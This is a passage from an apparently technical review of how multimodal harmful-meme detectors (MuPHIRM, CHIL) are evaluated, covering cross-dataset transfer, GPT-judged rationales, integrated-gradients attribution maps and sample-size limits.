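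When the detectors were trained on FHM, CHIL transferred worse than label-only training in seven of nine combinations. Including these, CHIL improved at most 24 of 36 results. CHIL did score much better on FHM itself, where Qwen2.5-VL rose from 60.4 with label-only training to 78.5 with CHIL, though the first version's label-only score of 73.7 would make that gain much smaller. The detector seems to have learned something specific to FHM.

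One possible reason is that FHM's disputed labels may have taught the detectors the habits of particular annotators. FHM also consists mainly of hate speech, while MuPHI includes fraud, pornography and physical harm. Saha and colleagues give this difference as the likely reason MuPHIRM transferred poorly from FHM to MuPHI. Adding FHM to the MuPHI training data didn't help. With the same amount of training, training on MuPHI alone gave an average of 63.2 on Harm-C and Harm-P, and training on a mixture of MuPHI and FHM gave 63.0.

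In the first version, the researchers also tested transfer between kinds of harm by training on three of MuPHI's categories and testing on the fourth. MuPHIRM scored 7.3 points higher on average than a detector trained only on labels. It scored 44.4 against 32.0 for physical harm, and 48.1 against 39.7 for hate speech. Random guessing scores about 50 on a balanced test, so if these tests were balanced, neither detector had learned to recognise the unfamiliar category.

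Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest that a detector can get a good transfer score from text alone. Evaluators should therefore repeat the text-only control on the new dataset. If a text-only copy of the detector transfers equally well, the improvement is not evidence that the detector has learned to combine image and text.

### Comparing rationales with human ones

To test the rationales, Saha and colleagues have a GPT model compare each one with MuPHI's gold rationale on five dimensions. The last two columns show how often untrained Qwen2.5-VL passed, first when it gave a judgement with an explanation, then when it reasoned step by step.

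| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | The same key people, objects, actions or symbols | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Text grounding | The same caption, slogan or implied wording | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Cross-modal integration | How image and text jointly produce the meaning | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Harm mechanism | The same reason for harm, such as fraud or stereotyping, or the same benign intent | 76.0% | 76.0% |
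| Verdict consistency | Whether the rationale supports the model's own verdict | 68.8% | 61.5% |

On the first four dimensions, a 0 means the component is missing, wrong or invented, a 1 means a vague match, a 2 means the main point is present but important specifics are missing, and a 3 means a close match. A score of at least 2 passes.

In this test, the untrained model nearly always identified the relevant objects and words but often failed to infer what they meant together. Across the untrained models in the study, the share of rationales with the right harm mechanism ranged from 52% to 76%. This supports Saha and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is combining the evidence.

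The lower end of that range may be worse than it looks. Half of the gold rationales explain why an item is benign, and the judge accepts "benign intent" as a mechanism. A model that interpreted everything as harmless could therefore be marked correct on about half of the items. Evaluators should report harm-mechanism results separately for harmful and benign items, because a detector could miss most of the harm and still have a respectable average.

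The consistency scores also show that when the untrained model reasoned step by step, its rationale failed to support its verdict in 37 of 96 cases. In one direct answer, it called the cooling towers "potentially BENIGN", then added that they could also be seen as implicitly harmful. For a third prompt, in which the model examines image and text separately, the paper gives a consistency of 95.8% in one place and an average of 0.67 in another. These two figures should be the same, because each answer scores either 0 or 1.

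The judge is prompted to penalise invented evidence and ignore fluency. But its only reference is the gold rationale, so it can't distinguish an invented detail from a real one that the rationale leaves out.

The gold rationales began as drafts by VLMs, so a detector can also score well by making the same choices as those VLMs. For the cooling towers, the detector trained on model-written rationales gave almost the same objection as the gold text, that the item ignores the risks of nuclear energy. The label-only detector instead raised the risk of people tampering with nuclear facilities. Yet the first detector was much worse at detecting harm on MuPHI overall.

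In a more independent test, people would write down the meaning of perhaps 100 items before seeing any model's draft. Other people could then rate the detector's rationales while looking at the image, without knowing which training produced each one. Comparing their ratings with the GPT model's would show how far the automatic scores can be trusted.

### What attribution maps can add

Saha and colleagues also use attribution maps to examine what influences the model's words. An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a chosen output. Their maps use a method from 2017 called integrated gradients. It starts from a neutral image $x'$, such as a black one, and gradually changes it into the real image $x$. The contribution of pixel $i$ to the model's output $F$ is

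$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The contributions add up to the change in the output. If the probability of the word "counterfeiting" is 2% for the black image and 62% for the printer picture, the contributions sum to 60 percentage points, and the map shows how they are distributed across the picture.

In the published examples, the label-only model's maps have no clear connection to the words "destruction" and "discrimination". After training with rewards, the word "problematic" depends on a fire and the word "fight" in one meme, and "discrimination" depends on the women another meme targets. Saha and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the rewards teach the model to process image and text together.

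A few selected maps can't establish this. The comparison also involves different output words, which may have different maps even within one model. The two versions of the paper describe the examples in nearly the same terms, but the first attributes them to MuPHIRM and the current one to CHIL, so the examples are weak evidence about either reward in particular.

Maps may be more useful for investigating mistakes. Pramanick and colleagues examined a meme that their detector had missed, though annotators had labelled it very harmful. The most influential parts of the image were scattered at random, and the system had detected the attributes "palace", "summer" and "mansion". These findings are consistent with the detector having overlooked the meme's context.

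For the printer item, a map that highlights the banknotes could come from a detector that uses the whole scene or from one that reacts to any banknotes. The map also explains a word in the rationale, which may not have influenced the verdict. An evaluator can use the map to choose an intervention, such as covering the printer but leaving the banknotes visible, and then check whether the verdict changes.

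### How many items are enough?

When two detectors judge the same 96 items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose there are eight such items, and the new detector is right on six and the other on two. The new detector's accuracy is then about four percentage points higher. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur 29% of the time.

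Results for single categories are even less certain. MuPHIRM correctly classified every harmful test item outside the fraud category, and most of its errors were false alarms on benign items. But each category has only 12 test items, and a detector that misses one harmful item in five would still get all 12 right about 7% of the time. Three training runs show how much the training varies, but they don't add test items. Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within two points would take about 860 items.

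The table shows which failure each test can reveal and which one it can miss.

| Test | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only or image-only copy | A score that needs only one half of the item | A detector that uses both halves but misreads them |
| Same picture, different caption | Verdicts that depend only on the picture | Verdicts that depend on the caption's tone |
| Same caption, different picture | Verdicts that depend only on the words | Verdicts that depend on suspicious objects |
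| Captions swapped between harmful items | Adding up suspicious halves without connecting them | A right verdict based on a wrong reading |
| Unfamiliar dataset | Habits learned from one dataset | Shortcuts that work on both datasets |
| Comparison with a checked rationale | A missing or wrong harm mechanism | Invented details, or a rationale that played no part in the verdict |
| Replacing the rationale | A verdict that ignores the rationale | A rationale that affects the verdict but misdescribes the image |
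| Covering a highlighted region | A region that doesn't affect the verdict | A misreading of what the region means |
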